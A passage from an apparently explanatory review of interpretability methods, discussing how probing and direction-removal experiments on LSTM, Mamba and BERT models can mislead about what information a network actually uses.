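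The LSTM result fails Jiang's own test. After the removal, a new probe could still read parity with 86% accuracy, so most of the information was still there, yet the LSTM's accuracy fell almost to chance. This shows that the LSTM depends on the deleted directions, but not what would happen if parity were fully removed.

On brackets, removing 100 random directions was also destructive, so little of the 93% loss can be attributed to bracket depth. The comparison is clearer when Jiang removes only 32 directions, which causes a loss of 83% for the probe's directions and 4% for random ones.

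Probes read parity almost perfectly from the last layer of one of the four Mamba networks. Removing 23 directions from that layer reduced a new probe to 51.4%, about chance, but the network lost no accuracy. This does not show that the network did not need parity. Presumably little more than a normalisation step and a linear output layer follows, so the network must still have obtained parity from somewhere. The vector's length may have encoded it. A linear probe cannot read parity from the length, but normalisation could turn it into a signal that a linear classifier can read.

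The layer where a probe is most accurate is not necessarily the layer where deleting the probe's direction affects the model most. In a pretrained 24-layer Mamba fine-tuned to count brackets, the probe was most accurate at the last layer (99.0%). Deleting its direction there lowered the model's accuracy by 0.7%, compared with 46% four layers earlier.

### How an intervention can mislead

Selectivity does not measure how the layers after the probed vector use it. An intervention can test this by deleting directions from the vector and measuring the change in the model's output. The result is most informative if a newly trained probe falls to chance accuracy and the output gets much worse than it does after a random deletion of the same size. In that case, the later layers depend on something in the deleted directions.

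Deleting one property may also delete information about another. In English, a word's grammatical role is correlated with its position, so deleting the role also deletes some information about position. A model that used only position would then make more errors, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that it had used grammar. Giving the model back the correct label, as Elazar and colleagues did, helps to detect this mistake, because the label alone would not restore the lost information about position.

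If removing the property does not change the output, the property may have survived in non-linear form. Xu and colleagues found that a removal that works against one kind of classifier can fail against another. A Transformer may also be able to recompute the property from the vectors of other words. Elazar and colleagues avoided this problem by changing the vectors just before the final prediction, but this test cannot detect whether earlier layers use the property. They suggest that BERT may already have processed phrase boundaries by then.

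Experiments that change a property instead of deleting it can also mislead. Jiang describes a 2024 result by Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues in which replacing part of a vector changed the output as if a feature had changed, but through a pathway that is normally dormant. A direction can therefore influence the output in such an experiment even if the model doesn't normally use it. The same caution applies to Nadaf's function vectors.
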